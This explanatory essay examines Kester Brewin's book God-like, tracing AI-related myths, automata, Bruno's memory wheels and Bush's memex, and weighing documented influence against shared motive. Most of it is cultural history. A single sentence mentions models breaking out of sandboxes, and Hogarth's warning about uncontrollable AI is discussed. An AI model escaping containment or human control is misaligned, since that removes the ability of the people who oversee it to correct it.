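# Kester Brewin's God-like and its 500-year history of artificial intelligence

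## What is God-like, and what does it claim?

*God-like: A 500-Year History of Artificial Intelligence in Myths, Machines, Monsters* is a short book by the British writer Kester Brewin, published in March 2024. Brewin treats today's artificial intelligence (AI) as the latest result of human desires that long predate computers. He traces those desires from a monk burned at the stake in 1600, through Faustus and Frankenstein, to the American computer pioneers of the twentieth century and ChatGPT.

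ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot built with machine learning, in which software improves at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. It runs on a large language model, a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the monk died at the", an untrained model assigns much the same probability to every possible continuation. If the next word in the training text is "stake", the training procedure shifts the model's internal numbers slightly to make "stake" more probable after those words, then goes on to the next piece of text. After an enormous number of such corrections, the model can continue almost any passage, and further training enables it to answer questions. The model starts without any word meanings built in. In a book excerpt in Fortune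 (2026), the writer Robert Wright recalls assuming in 1983, as most people in AI then did, that a human would have to supply them.

### The author and the book

Brewin came to this subject from teaching and theology. He was born into a Yorkshire vicarage and taught mathematics in South East London for more than twenty years, according to Everand's *Kester Brewin*, an online bookseller's author page. According to John Murray Press' *Kester Brewin*, his first book, *The Complex Christ*, appeared in 2004, when he was teaching part-time and consulting for BBC Education. He later wrote *Mutiny*, about pirates, and *Getting High*, about the human wish to fly. He was describing technology in religious terms well before ChatGPT. In a talk that TEDxExeter's *Kester Brewin* dates to 2017, he compared screens to LSD and spoke of people's "almost spiritual-level devotion" to their devices.

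He then joined the Institute for the Future of Work, a London research body that studies how AI and automation affect jobs. *Kester Brewin*, a speaker's biography from the Christian arts festival Greenbelt, lists him as the institute's Head of Communications. By February 2025, when he wrote about graduate careers in *From skills to capabilities* (Brewin, 2025), he was associate director for communications and training development. The institute's staff list, *The team*, still gives that as his post. So he works among people who research automation, but his own work is writing and explaining, and *God-like* is a book for general readers.

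Vaux Publishing published the 212-page *God-Like*, and an audiobook narrated by Brewin followed in 2025. Vaux is also the name of an alternative Christian community that Brewin helped to found, according to the programme note for his festival talk *We are strange*. Expanding Mind's podcast listing for *Getting High* names Vaux as the publisher of that earlier book too. The shared name suggests that the imprint belongs to Brewin or his circle.

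### The thesis and the episodes

According to the publisher's description, Brewin's *God-like* argues that AI is "both stunningly new and rooted in the most ancient human desires". The description says the book also covers the myths, machines and monsters that "have influenced the development" of AI, and offers some guidance on living alongside it.

That description is also the main evidence for which episodes are in the book. It begins with three scenes about people who are unnamed but easy to recognise. The monk who went to the stake in 1600, supposedly for claiming to have built a device that would let him know all things, is the Italian philosopher Giordano Bruno. The scientist who watched Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, and then outlined a "memory machine" to help end war is Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. The "ex-soldier" who after 25 years unveiled a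 machine for augmenting human intellect is the engineer Douglas Engelbart. The description also names Frankenstein, Faustus, the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel and Silicon Valley. The subtitle's 500 years probably count from the ceiling, which Michelangelo finished painting in 1512, since Bruno died only 424 years before the book was published.

Reviewers of Brewin's *God-like* on the book site Goodreads mention a history of cybernetics, a discussion of workers who lose their jobs to machine learning, and a long last chapter on how to govern AI. Cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication through feedback in animals and machines.

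### A history of the technology, or of the impulse?

"Influenced the development" is a much harder claim to establish than "rooted in ancient desires". To establish influence, a history of the technology has to show how one piece of work led to another, including who read whom, what they took over and what they built with it. Showing that people in 1600 wanted something that people in 2024 also wanted is enough for a history of the impulse behind the technology.

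Nick Hilton, who interviewed Brewin just before publication, presented the book as a history of the impulse towards AI. In the episode notes to *A Brief History of (predominantly Artificial) Intelligence*, he advised listeners to think of it not as a history of AI "per se" but as a history of what had led people "inexorably" towards AI. This is the more modest reading, and probably the fairer one, but Hilton's wording also makes stronger claims. His notes, which also appear on the page of *The Ned Ludd Radio Hour*, describe the book as tracing the ideas that "underpin" ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E back to their roots, and an idea that underpins a program is much more than an impulse. "Inexorably" is stronger still, because it implies that the impulse was bound to end in AI, which no collection of likenesses between old stories and new machines could show.

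The book's publicity is inconsistent in the same way. A shorter description of Brewin's *God-like*, reprinted on the Living Library website, mentions the ancient desires and asks what the old myths can teach about surviving alongside AI, but it makes no claim of influence. The description of his 2024 Greenbelt festival talk, *A 500-year history of AI*, is nearly identical, except that "thrive" replaces "survive". But the notes to his interview with Gareth Mitchell on the technology podcast Somewhere on Earth do claim that myths, machines and monsters influenced how AI developed. TechRadar's *If we don’t like it, we’ll kill it*, an article on David Bradley and Kelly Vero's book *Myth-Made Machines*, makes a similar claim, stating outright that science fiction influenced people's present relationship with AI as well as predicting it.

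Two terms help to keep the claims apart. A link between two episodes is a **documented influence** if there is evidence that the later person knew and used the earlier work. Such evidence might be a citation, a letter, an interview, or a design with a recognisable borrowed part. Two episodes have a **shared motive** if the people in them wanted similar things, but there is no evidence that one episode led to the other. Flight, the subject of *Getting High*, provides examples of both. The Wright brothers worked from glider data that Otto Lilienthal had published, which is a documented influence. Icarus and the Wrights have a shared motive because they all wanted to fly, but no one took a wing design from the myth.

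The first definition requires that someone used a story, so knowing it is not enough. An engineer may have read *Frankenstein* at school and built nothing differently because of it. A story can also affect what people fear, fund or name without affecting the design of any machine. That influence is real and sometimes recorded, but it affects how people receive the technology, and showing it does not show where the technology came from. "Shared motive" is a judgment based on the current evidence. Some influences leave no trace, and a newly found letter could move an episode from one category to the other.

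How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the book. Shared motives explain little about why AI exists in its present form, because as far as anyone can tell, the machines would be the same without Bruno. A reader who wants to learn from old stories how to live with new machines doesn't need a historical link, and can take a warning from Faustus's bargain even if no programmer ever read Marlowe's play. But the warning applies only if people who deploy AI are knowingly giving something up for power or knowledge. Whether they are is a question about the present, which AI's historical lineage can't settle.

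### Where the title comes from

*God-like* takes its title from an essay that Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, wrote for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. The publisher, referring to Hogarth, says that the UK government's lead on AI "hailed" the technology as "god-like".

Hogarth meant the phrase as a warning. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-like AI* (2023), a notice of the essay dated 14 April, quotes his central claim that god-like AI "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He wanted companies to collaborate instead of racing one another, accept some government oversight, and invest more in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The phrase referred to a hypothetical AI of vastly superhuman power that companies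 were trying to build, not to the chatbots then on the market.

He also wrote the essay as a private investor. The UK government announced his appointment two months later, on 18 June 2023, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce had an initial £100 million for work on foundation models (general-purpose systems, such as large language models, trained on massive data sets), and safety research was to be a key focus. As its chair, Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, so "lead on AI" is a fair enough description of the job he later held. His message stayed the same in the announcement, where he called AI safety a field that had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

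The publisher's sentence thus turns a warning about future systems into praise for existing ones, and adds that "we finally welcome this stunning technology amongst us". The difference matters because the phrase is also the book's title, and the meaning of a comparison with Frankenstein's creature depends on whether the god-like machine is already here or is something that companies might still decide not to build. Blurbs are written to sell books, and at least one reader found Brewin himself much more careful.

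### Reception

No newspaper or academic journal appears to have reviewed *God-like* at length. The book has drawn endorsements, podcast interviews and a few readers' comments, and the warmest of these come from people who know Brewin.

The economist Christopher Pissarides, who shared the Nobel Prize in 2010, supplied the line at the head of the publisher's description. He called the book a fascinating account of a centuries-old desire to build machines of higher intelligence, and of "our agony about what to do with them" now that they exist. Pissarides co-founded the institute where Brewin works. He also led the inquiry that the Institute for the Future of Work's *The Pissarides Review* presents, a study of how automation affects work and wellbeing across the UK, which published its final report in January 2025. His praise is a colleague's. (The publisher printed a second endorsement, "a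 must-read", over the name of ChatGPT.)

Tripp Fuller, the theologian who hosts the podcast Homebrewed Christianity, calls Brewin a friend and the book "the most compelling radical theological text I have read". Radical theologians, broadly, keep the stories, language and communal habits of religion but give up the idea of a God outside the world who guarantees its order. Brewin's use of the idea goes back at least to *Mutiny*. The introduction to *The Prodigal Rebel*, an extract from that book, describes a reading of the parable of the Prodigal Son that finds a fight against God at the core of theology. In *Prodigal Pirate Tragedy?*, a response to the same reading, the preacher Pastor Dawn explains the point as taking responsibility for who we are instead of deferring to "the Big Other", a psychoanalytic term for an imagined authority that makes sense of everything. A machine that people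 treat as all-knowing would fit that description well.

In the notes to Homebrewed Christianity's *Kester Brewin*, Fuller praises *God-like* more for what it says about public life than for what it says about machines. He thinks the book shows how poor in symbols a public sphere run as a market has become, and how much wisdom religious reflection has stored up. He also admires its closing call to community. The interview podcast War Machine repeated his endorsement when Brewin was a guest. Anyone who reads *God-like* as Fuller does will not much mind whether Bruno influenced Bush, since they will value the old stories as aids to thought.

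Tad DeLay, also a writer, gives a rather different impression of the book. In a Goodreads review of 1 April 2024, he recommended it as a clear history of AI and cybernetics "from the 1940s to present (plus some older precursors)". DeLay describes himself as generally sceptical of the hype around AI, and he thought Brewin was measured about what the technology can and cannot do. Forty ratings on the same page average about 3.6 stars out of five, with seven readers giving one or two stars.

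DeLay's parenthesis is a useful indication of how the book divides its space. Another Goodreads reviewer, Davide, puts the last chapter at about a quarter of the book, or some fifty of its 212 pages. If both are right, the postwar history and the closing argument take up most of the book, leaving the rest for the more than four centuries between the Sistine ceiling and the Second World War.

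## What do the myths, automata and monster stories contribute?

In describing Brewin's book, the publisher names three works from before the computer age: the Sistine Chapel ceiling, *Faustus* and *Frankenstein*. Histories of artificial life usually also include examples such as the Greek bronze giant Talos, the golem of Prague and the clockwork duck that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited in the 1730s. Some of these may be the "older precursors" that Tad DeLay noticed, but neither the publisher nor any named reader mentions them, so crediting Brewin with an argument about them would be speculation.

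### The Sistine ceiling

Michelangelo began painting the Sistine Chapel ceiling in 1508. In its most famous panel, *The Creation of Adam*, God flies in from the right and reaches toward Adam, who lies on the left with one hand raised. Their fingers have not quite touched. In Genesis, God breathes life into Adam's nostrils, but Michelangelo depicted the moment through the gap between two fingers, a detail that later artists could easily crop and copy.

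Illustrators of AI have very often copied Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. The anthropologist Beth Singler examined 79 pictures in which a human hand and a robotic or digital hand almost touch, including one that the European Commission used for its expert group on AI. In 53 of them the machine has Adam's place and the human has God's, which fits a story of people creating AI. The other 26 reverse the places, but Singler attributes this to the designers' taste and doubts that they meant to show AI creating humans. Many of the pictures also add a spark between the fingertips, which Singler connects with Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs' muscles and with *Frankenstein*.

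Language Log's *The hand of GOD GPT* discusses a 2023 example, a picture that the news site VentureBeat placed above a story about the AI company Cohere. The post jokingly asks whether the picture presents a language model as the creator, then observes that the story, which reported a business partnership, is far more ordinary.

The hands in pictures that accompany articles about AI are recognisably borrowed from Michelangelo's Creation of Adam, so his influence on those pictures is documented. But engineers didn't need the fresco to build anything.

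Brewin reads the creation story differently. In a passage from the book's conclusion, quoted by a Goodreads reader, he points out that humans arrived on the sixth day and the next day was a day off. He concludes that "we were born to laziness", and describes the history of technology as a long attempt to get out of work. His examples include the dishwasher and the webcam, which some computer scientists invented to save themselves a walk downstairs to check the coffee pot. Although this motive explains the dishwasher well, it fits Faustus poorly, because he already has a servant and wants to know and command everything.

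### What Faustus buys

Christopher Marlowe wrote his play around 1590. It is probably the version that Brewin uses, because the publisher spells the name as Marlowe did. (Goethe called his scholar Faust, and let him escape damnation.)

In *The Tragical History of Doctor Faustus*, Faustus summons the devil Mephistopheles and offers to surrender his soul to Lucifer, whom Mephistopheles serves. In return he wants twenty-four years of life "in all voluptuousness", with Mephistopheles to bring him anything he asks for, answer any question, kill his enemies and always obey him. He signs a deed in his own blood with five articles: Faustus may become a spirit, and Mephistopheles will serve him, bring him whatever he desires, stay invisible in his house, and appear to him at any time in any shape Faustus likes. When the term ends, Lucifer may take his body as well as his soul.

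Faustus gets less than he expected. He asks about the planets and dismisses the answers as "freshmen's suppositions". When he asks who made the world, Mephistopheles refuses to tell him because it would work against hell. Faustus protests that the deed covers every question, but Mephistopheles had explained at their first meeting that he could do only what Lucifer commanded. By then, Faustus had already judged him "full of obedience and humility" because he had changed his costume once.

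This may be the most useful part of the play for someone who uses a commercial chatbot. The chatbot answers the user, but the company that trained it decides what it will refuse and what the user gives up in return. The bargain itself is a weaker comparison. Faustus knows the terms and suffers the consequences himself. Mephistopheles has told him plainly that hell is real, though Faustus replies that he thinks it a fable. The danger Hogarth described would affect everyone, including the many people who never agreed to any bargain.

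### Was Frankenstein wrong to make the creature, or to leave it?

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), Victor Frankenstein reads the alchemists as a boy, studies chemistry at the University of Ingolstadt and discovers how to bring dead matter to life. He works in secret for nearly two years, neglects his family and takes his materials from charnel houses, the dissecting room and the slaughterhouse. He makes the body eight feet tall because tiny parts would slow him down. He imagines that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source". On a November night the creature opens its eyes, and Victor runs out of the room. Later it comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand, and he runs again.

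The creature learns by trial and error to keep a fire going and cook food. Villagers attack him with stones. He hides beside a cottage, secretly gathers firewood for the poor family inside, and learns to speak by listening to them. He calls speech a "godlike science". When he shows himself, the son of the family beats him. He then kills Victor's young brother William and plants evidence that gets a servant, Justine, hanged. Meeting Victor in the Alps, he asks for a female companion and promises to leave human society with her. Victor agrees, but tears the second body apart before it can live. The creature kills Victor's friend Clerval and then his bride, Elizabeth. Victor hunts him into the Arctic and dies there.

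Many readers think Victor's crime was to make the creature at all, and Victor often agrees. He offers his story as a lesson in "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". The Evangelical Alliance's *Frankenstein, transhumanism and the love of God* applies this lesson to AI because people, it argues, cannot foresee the consequences of what they make, as God can. This would mean that AI companies should leave some systems unbuilt, and have to decide whether to build a system before they start.

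Bruno Latour, the French philosopher of science, argued instead that Frankenstein's crime was that he "abandoned the creature to itself", and that people must care for their technologies as they care for their children (quoted in The New Atlantis). The Star's opinion article *Fight AI's Frankenstein fate* (2025) gives the lesson as "don't walk away from what you create", and treats the choice made after creation as the decisive one. On this view, a company may build a powerful system, but must then monitor it, correct it and answer for the harm it does.

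The order of events supports Latour. Victor flees before the creature has done anything wrong, and the murders follow a long run of rejections. In the Alps, Victor admits that he is feeling a creator's duties for the first time, and that he should have made the creature happy before complaining of his wickedness. Interalia Magazine's *AI and the idea of the human* notes that Victor never names the creature, whereas God names Adam. But much of the evidence comes from the creature, who has killed a child and wants a favour from his listener. The University of Oxford's *Frankenstein by Mary Shelley* presents exclusion as the creature's own explanation of his crimes: "misery made me a fiend". The villagers and cottagers also reject him for his looks without Victor's encouragement, so a devoted maker might not have been enough.

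The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about the second creature. If Victor's fault was neglecting the first, he should keep his promise to make her, since the creature says a companion would make him peaceful. If his fault was reckless making, destroying her is the first responsible thing he does. His own reasons for destroying her are that he cannot know whether she would honour an agreement made before she existed, or whether the pair would have children. As he dies, he still believes he owed the creature happiness, but thinks he owed more to other people. Shelley leaves the dispute open. According to an annotated text of *Frankenstein*, Victor's own hubris is to blame in the 1818 edition, while her 1831 revision puts him at the mercy of fate or chance.

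Guillermo del Toro's 2025 film brought the novel back into discussions of AI. WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025) featured Eileen Hunt, who wrote *Artificial Life After Frankenstein*, along with a film writer and an AI ethicist. But the film is a poor guide to the dispute. According to Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment*, del Toro cut the creature's murders and his demand for a companion, the parts of the plot that make it hard to blame everything on the abandonment. In Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025), whose title warns against the easy version of the AI comparison, the writer admits to thinking of the comparison as soon as the trailer appeared with its tagline "Only monsters play God".

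Latour's advice is good as long as the makers can still step in. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but not a model that other people have already downloaded, and nobody could correct a god-like AI that had escaped human control. So Latour's reading suits most of the products now on sale, but for the systems Hogarth feared, the warning against making them is more apt.

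No one who has described Brewin's book says which reading he takes. The publisher promises that people can "learn to live alongside" AI, which sounds closer to Latour's reading because it assumes that AI has already been made.

### Servants, guards and a fraudulent duck

The philosopher Stephen Cave, in *Why we like a good robot story*, traces stories about machines with minds back almost three thousand years, to the *Iliad*. Homer describes how the disabled metalworking god Hephaestus made golden handmaidens who can think and speak, and who bustle about supporting him. Kanta Dihal, who edited *AI Narratives* with Cave and others, makes a claim very close to Brewin's thesis. She told Dave Roos of History.com that the quest for AI is "fundamental to who we are as humans".

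Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if tools could do their work unaided, like the self-moving tripods that Hephaestus also made, masters would have no need of slaves. Brewin's remark about laziness belongs to the same tradition, but Aristotle's version is less comfortable because it makes clear that slaves were doing the work.

In Greek myth, the bronze giant Talos guarded Crete by patrolling the island and throwing rocks at approaching ships. A single vein ran through his body, closed by a nail at the ankle. The sorceress Medea destroyed him, in one version by promising him immortality and then pulling out the nail. Science News' *Our fascination with robots goes all the way back to antiquity*, a review of the book *Gods and Robots*, treats the myth as an early attempt to think about artificial life. The further comparison of Talos to a security robot that an attacker talks into switching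 off its own defences comes from modern readers, not from the myth.

The golem is a human figure that a rabbi shapes from clay and brings to life with holy words. In an essay for Google Arts & Culture, the curator Emily D. Bilski explains that the word appears once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it means something unformed. Commentators in the Talmud read the verse as spoken by Adam and took "golem" to mean his body before it had a soul. Michelangelo painted him in roughly that state. In the best-known legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes a golem to serve or protect the Jewish community, and has to stop it when it runs wild. In some versions he writes the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead, and rubs out the first letter to leave the word for "dead". Loew died in 1609, but the printed versions that name him as the golem's maker date from the nineteenth century, so the legend is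 poor evidence of what anyone in his Prague was trying to build.

Vaucanson built automata, self-moving machines that imitate living things. His flute player of 1738 had bellows for lungs and moving lips, tongue and fingers, and it played the flute by blowing into it. The duck came next. A falling weight turned a cylinder inside the pedestal, and raised pieces on the cylinder pushed levers that moved the duck's body. It flapped its wings, drank, stretched out its neck to take grain from a spectator's hand, and excreted after a pause.

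Vaucanson claimed that the grain dissolved in the duck's stomach and passed out through tubes. It actually stopped in a container at the bottom of the throat, and the droppings, which he had prepared in advance, came from a separate compartment. Clockwork could copy movement, but nobody in the 1730s could build a machine that reproduced the chemistry of digestion. Vaucanson also had a paying audience to satisfy. Spectators saw grain go in and droppings come out, but could not tell whether anything had happened in between. People who judge a chatbot's reasoning only by its answers are in much the same position.

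Riskin (2019), in *A short history of the early days of artificial intelligence*, argues that attempts to make thinking machines go back long before the mid-twentieth century, when many people suppose the field began. Vaucanson's duck did no thinking, but it fits into such a history as evidence of ambition, because he was trying to find out how much of an animal he could rebuild.

### Did the stories influence AI?

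The best-documented cases involve the golem. In 1964 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published *God and Golem, Inc.*, in which he called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague. He was writing about machines that learn, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel. To explain the danger he used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener feared that a machine would follow its instructions just as literally, without accounting for what its owners had left unsaid.

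Wiener used the stories to explain a problem that he had found in engineering. He had been working on feedback and control since the war, and Samuel's program already existed. The stories therefore contributed to the warnings about AI rather than to the machines. That contribution matters because people who build AI still struggle to specify what they want.

The computer Golem Aleph, or "Golem No. 1", is an even clearer case. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, suggested the name after hearing that the machine was complete. Chaim Pekeris, who led the project, accepted on condition that Scholem come and explain it. Scholem did so in June 1965, in a speech inaugurating the computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. He compared the letters that animate a golem with the ones and zeros inside the computer, and ended by asking both golem and maker to develop peacefully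 and not destroy the world. The legend influenced the computer's name but cannot have influenced its design, because the engineers had finished before Scholem spoke to them.

*Frankenstein* influenced robotics indirectly, through Isaac Asimov. He was tired of plots in which robots turn on their makers, and he named the novel as a source of them. From 1940 he wrote instead about robots as engineered products with built-in safeguards. Joseph Engelberger, whose company installed the first industrial robot at a General Motors plant in 1961, credited Asimov's stories with his interest in robots. The stories therefore helped bring the robot to market, but the arm itself came from a patent by the inventor George Devol and only repeated stored movements.

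Only Vaucanson has a technical link to computing, and it comes through his loom rather than his duck. In 1741 the French government made him an inspector of silk manufacture, and he went on to build an automatic loom. Joseph-Marie Jacquard studied it some sixty years later and developed a loom that followed patterns on punched cards. Charles Babbage then planned to use Jacquard's cards to control his Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that he designed in the 1830s but never finished. A history that includes the duck but omits the loom leaves out this influence, even if the duck makes a better story.

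Talos, Hephaestus's handmaidens and Faustus are connected to artificial intelligence only by motive, and the motive varies. Wilks's (2020) lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Religion*, which starts from Wiener, separates the wish to make human-like things from the wish to augment humans and the wish for a machine that is a god. The golem and Frankenstein's creature reflect the first wish, while Faustus wants more power for himself. The plural in "the most ancient human desires" is therefore at least accurate.

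### Do the stories inform or mislead?

One objection to using the old stories is that they mislead people about real AI systems. In *Ancient dreams of intelligent machines*, an essay republished on the website Brewminate, Cave and Dihal begin with a legend that Descartes owned a mechanical copy of his dead daughter. They use it to show that for nearly three millennia some people have hoped machines would overcome natural limits, even death, while others have found them unnatural and terrifying. They think responses to AI are still polarised in this way. In a 2018 Royal Society report, they and their colleagues warned that the popular fixation on human-like robots and extreme outcomes could distort public debate about AI.

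*Frankenstein* shows how this can happen. Victor works alone, and his creature wakes in a single moment with its own feelings and wishes. A language model has no body and is built through months of small numerical adjustments. It involves thousands of people, including those who wrote its training text, funded it or put it to use. Anyone who looks for a single Victor may blame one famous executive and overlook the hospital or bank that installed the system without testing it.

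Stories shape what builders attempt and what the public expects, so people who make or regulate AI need to know them. This is the usual reply to the objection, but it doesn't answer it, because a misleading story can also be influential, and its influence is then part of the problem. Investors, for example, could be misled. Falk (2025), in *'Artificial intelligence' myths have existed for centuries*, sets the old myths beside the current rush of investment in AI, which many commentators compare with the dotcom bubble of the 1990s.

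The objection has also lost some of its force since 2018. TechRadar observes that people joke about Skynet and HAL 9000, the murderous computers of *The Terminator* and *2001*, whenever a company holds back a model as too powerful or a model breaks out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The jokes may exaggerate the machine's malice, but the events are real. A story is most useful when it describes the mechanism correctly. "The Monkey's Paw" does this, because a machine that follows its instructions too literally can cause harm without malice. The image of a spark between two fingertips is less useful because it explains nothing about how AI works.

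The old stories now also affect machines through the training text of language models, which includes *Frankenstein*, *Doctor Faustus* and a great deal of robot fiction. A chatbot that writes that it is lonely or wants to be free may be continuing a plot that Shelley helped to establish, so its words alone are weak evidence that it has either feeling.

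## Does a line run from Bruno's memory wheels to Bush and Engelbart?

The publisher's description of Brewin's book opens with three real inventors, Bruno, Bush and Engelbart. It presents their scenes as one continuous story in which Engelbart "finally unveils this" machine, as though he had built the one Bush outlined. A reader could easily conclude that each man continued the work of the one before.

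### How Bruno's wheels worked

Bruno taught the art of memory, an old technique for remembering things by attaching vivid images to an ordered set of places. In *The Art of Memory*, Yates (1966) retells the legend of its origin. The Greek poet Simonides left a banquet just before the roof fell in and crushed the other guests. Their relatives could not recognise the bodies, but Simonides identified them by remembering where each guest had been sitting. Roman orators used the same principle to memorise speeches. A speaker memorised a large building room by room, then imagined an object in each room to represent a point of his speech, perhaps an anchor for a passage about the navy. As he spoke, he walked through the building in his mind and collected the objects in order.

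Bruno learned the art of memory as a young Dominican friar in Naples. He fled the convent in 1576, and his memory later won him an audience with King Henri III in Paris. The king asked whether his memory was natural or came from magic, and Bruno later said he had proved that it came from science. In 1582 he dedicated *De umbris idearum* ("On the Shadows of Ideas") to the king. The book put the images used in the art of memory onto rotating wheels of letters, an idea Bruno took from the medieval Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull. Llull's letters stood for basic concepts, and turning one wheel against another paired each concept with all the others. Láng, in *Combinatorial Wheels and Movable Alphabets*, finds similar wheels in fortune-telling, ritual magic and ciphers, so the device was not unusual.

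Bruno's simplest version has two wheels and thirty letters, made up of the 23 letters of the Latin alphabet and a few from Greek and Hebrew for foreign sounds. Each letter stands for a mythological character on one wheel and for that character's usual action on the other. In *Ars combinatoria and Ars memoriae in Giordano Bruno*, Matteoli explains that A is Lycaon at his banquet and B is Deucalion throwing stones. Lycaon throwing stones therefore spells AB. A third wheel adds an object, and in an example from Art of Memory's *Giordano Bruno's Memory Systems*, Perseus at a banquet with a hood spells MAD.

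In the full version, Bruno combined each of the thirty letters with each of five vowels and put all 150 pairs, such as MA and RO, on each of five wheels. In a passage from *The Search for the Perfect Language* reprinted on the website Samizdat, Umberto Eco writes that the wheels give a scene a person, an action, an emblem, a bystander and the circumstances.

Yates prints enough of Bruno's lists to spell a short word. On the first wheel, RO is Tubal and MA is Chiron. On the second, RO is the lyre, which Tubal invented, and MA is surgery, which Bruno credits to Chiron. Tubal performing surgery spells ROMA, and Chiron playing the lyre spells MARO, Virgil's surname. A word of five such syllables, like the Latin *numeratore*, would need all five wheels, beginning with Prometheus (NU) casting a spell (ME).

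Each of the five wheels can stop at any of its 150 images independently of the others, so together they have 150⁵ settings, or 75,937,500,000. A person has to learn only 750 images to use them. Nearly all the settings spell nonsense, but the spare settings were useful because Bruno wanted to be able to remember words he had never encountered, including Persian and Arabic words and the names of rare plants.

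This is how Rita Sturlese, who edited the text in 1991, understood the wheels. Yates had thought they worked by magic. One wheel carries images of the planets and the zodiac, most of them copied from Cornelius Agrippa's manual of magic, and Yates called it the "astral power station" of the system. On her reading, someone who memorised these images would draw on the powers of the stars and see the universe as a unity. Eco sides with Sturlese. His best argument is that Bruno suggests ways of managing without the fourth and fifth wheels, because few words contain syllables of four or five letters. Someone memorising words would have reason to economise like this, but a magician composing powerful scenes would not. Sturlese's reading explains the mechanism better, but leaves open why Bruno took most of these images from a book of magic.

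Bruno drew his memory wheels in a book and did not build a machine. The drawings showed which images to combine, and the reader combined them in his head. Matteoli calls the rotating wheels "only a symbol" of a mental procedure.

### What did Bruno die for?

According to Brewin's publisher, Bruno died because he said he had built a device that would enable him "to know all things". The phrase summarises his ambition reasonably well. Yates paraphrases him as asking what people could not "memorise, understand, and do" once they grasped the parts of the universe in their proper order.

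The art of memory also led Bruno to his accuser, Giovanni Mocenigo, a Venetian nobleman who invited him to Venice to teach it and denounced him to the Inquisition in 1592. Yates supposes that Mocenigo did so after learning the secrets he had paid for, and she places the art "at the very centre of the life and death of Bruno".

But the charges were mostly about doctrine. The full record of Bruno's trial in Rome is lost, but in a surviving summary witnesses accuse him of denying the Trinity, the divinity of Christ and the change of bread into Christ's body at Mass. They also say he taught that many worlds exist and that souls pass from one body to another, and that he practised magic. In 1599 the inquisitors told him to renounce eight propositions. He finally refused and died at the stake on 17 February 1600.

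No complete list of the eight propositions survives, so the exact grounds for Bruno's sentence are unknown, but no known charge concerns a device for knowing everything. The accusation of magic comes closest, and Bruno had to defend himself for owning a book on magic images. The publisher seems to have presented the reason for Bruno's journey to Venice as the reason for his execution.

### The memex is older than the bomb

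Bush was an engineer who directed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development and coordinated the work of some six thousand scientists. In *As We May Think* (*The Atlantic*, July 1945), he proposed the memex, a desk that would hold a person's whole library on microfilm. *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex* (Barnet, 2008) describes how it was meant to work. The owner would type a book's code on a keyboard, and the title page would appear on one of two slanting screens. The owner could also write notes with a stylus and photograph new papers onto the film.

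Bush thought libraries made knowledge hard to find because they filed it by letter or number. A reader had to work down from class to subclass to reach one item, then come out and start again for the next. He argued that the mind goes straight from one thing to another by association, so the memex should do the same.

Bush's example is a man who wonders why the short Turkish bow seemed to beat the English longbow in the Crusades. The man finds an encyclopedia article and then a passage in a history book, puts them side by side on the two screens, and presses a key. The machine records a code on each item so that either can call up the other. He then adds material on elasticity and a page of his own notes. Bush called such a chain a trail. Years later, when the man is talking to a friend about how people resist new inventions, he remembers the bows, runs through the trail again, and copies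 it for the friend's memex.

The publisher says Bush outlined this machine after "having witnessed" Trinity, the atomic test of 16 July 1945. Bush did watch the test, but his essay had already gone to press. In an extract on Simon Fraser University's *Vannevar Bush*, he writes that the scientists' wartime partnership "appears to be approaching an end", and *The Atlantic*'s editor looks ahead to "when the fighting has ceased".

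The idea itself was much older. Bush recalled starting on the design in the early 1930s, and he described a similar device in a letter of 1937 to Warren Weaver, as Barnet reports. Physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, so the letter is earlier than the discovery that made the bomb possible. In 1939 Bush wrote a full description under the title "Mechanization and the Record". (Monoskop's *Vannevar Bush* lists it as an article in *Fortune*, while Barnet cites it from his private papers.)

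The publisher's mistake may have an innocent explanation. *Life* magazine ran a shortened version of *As We May Think* on 10 September 1945, a month after Hiroshima. Its readers learned of the memex, which that version summed up as "an aid to memory", after the bomb, even though Bush had thought of it earlier.

Bush ended his 1945 essay with the hope that people would grow wiser by using the record of what they know, and the fear that they might perish in conflict before they learned how. He did not present the memex there as a way to "help end war on earth". The publisher's phrase is closer to what he wrote in 1959, when he imagined sons inheriting and improving their fathers' memexes until there were leaders wise enough that "the world can be saved from its follies".

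### Had Bush heard of Bruno?

There is no sign that Bush knew of Bruno's wheels, and Barnet explains the whole design of the memex without Bruno. Barnet traces it to machines that Bush was already building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including the Comparator, a code-breaking device for the US Navy, and the Rapid Selector. The Rapid Selector was meant to find documents by running coded microfilm past a light sensor at 60,000 items a minute, but the engineers found that film warped at such speeds. The idea of trails came from colleagues who compared the brain to a network of electrical relays.

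Bush could have read about Bruno without mentioning it, but he would have had few chances to learn how the wheels worked. Yates first showed her reconstruction of them in a lecture in 1952. In 1966 she wrote that there was still no modern book in English on the history of the art of memory. She compared such systems with computers herself, likening sixteenth-century interest in them to the popular interest in "the mind machines of today". But she warned that this approach "does not really begin to explain Bruno's effort", because Bruno was looking for the divine.

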